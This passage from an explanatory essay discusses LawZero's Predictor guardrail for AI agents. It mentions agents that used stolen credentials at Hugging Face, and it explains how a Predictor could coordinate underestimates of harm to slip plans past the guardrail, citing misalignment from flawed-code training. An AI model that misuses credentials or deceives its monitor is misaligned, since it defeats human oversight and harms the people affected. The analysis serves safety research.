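The measure is very sensitive to rare disasters, which is probably desirable. But a threshold of 1 would allow an answer that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 50%, so designers might also want to limit the absolute increase in risk.

The same check can be applied to an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and other software compares them with fixed limits before allowing the installation. This partly answers Gwern, because a program can check actions far faster than a person. Such a guardrail might well have stopped the agents that used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, provided every tool call had to pass through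 it.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, under certain assumptions. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 20 independent errors, each with a 10% chance, the probability would be one in 10²⁰. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because errors can have a common cause. In the models trained on flawed code, a single internal feature affected answers on many unrelated subjects. However, those models' training data pushed them toward bad behavior, and LawZero's rules are meant to exclude such data.

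The theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. The paper also gives requirements for sorting facts from communication acts but no finished method, and the sorting could be difficult. For instance, a government's unemployment figure is both a measurement and a statement by the government.

### Harm from honest answers

An honest system could still do harm without anyone misusing it. Gwern notes that people regularly blame route planners for Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down.

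Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and the journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app shows them a very short side street that lets them use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. Each driver gains by taking it, so they all do, and the journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Anyone who went back to a wide road would need 85 minutes.

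The app gave every driver true and useful advice. A guardrail that examined one answer at a time would probably approve all 4,000, because one more car hardly delays anybody. To catch this kind of harm, the guardrail would have to assess the combined effect of all the answers a policy produces. Traffic delays are minor, but advice to sell shares or leave a city could cause more serious harm in the same way.

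### Whether companies would accept the limit

Karnofsky answered the objection that somebody would build agents anyway by arguing that a programmer who releases a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals is ignoring ordinary caution, and is unlikely to use anyone's theory of safe agents either. The remedy is to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That seems right, but it makes tool AI a rule that someone has to enforce rather than a technical solution.

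One of his readers compared agents to the atomic bomb and thought people would inevitably build whatever they could imagine. Another pointed out that nobody is known to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout. So restraint is possible, but unlike a cobalt bomb, an agent can earn its owner money as soon as it is running.

LawZero's plan no longer depends on people not using AI agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could use the same mathematics to build an agent on top of the Predictor, with similar guarantees. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading models are advancing fast and are expensive to match.

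A guardrail has better commercial prospects than a pure tool, since a company can add it to agents it already sells. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that it will work only if companies choose to use it. Their choice would depend a lot on how often the guardrail raises false alarms. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a job and the guardrail wrongly blocks one in 200, the agent will stop about five times per job, and fewer than 1% of jobs will run without interruption. At one wrong block in 10,000, about 90% would. A company whose agents kept stopping would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking, which would let more harmful actions through.
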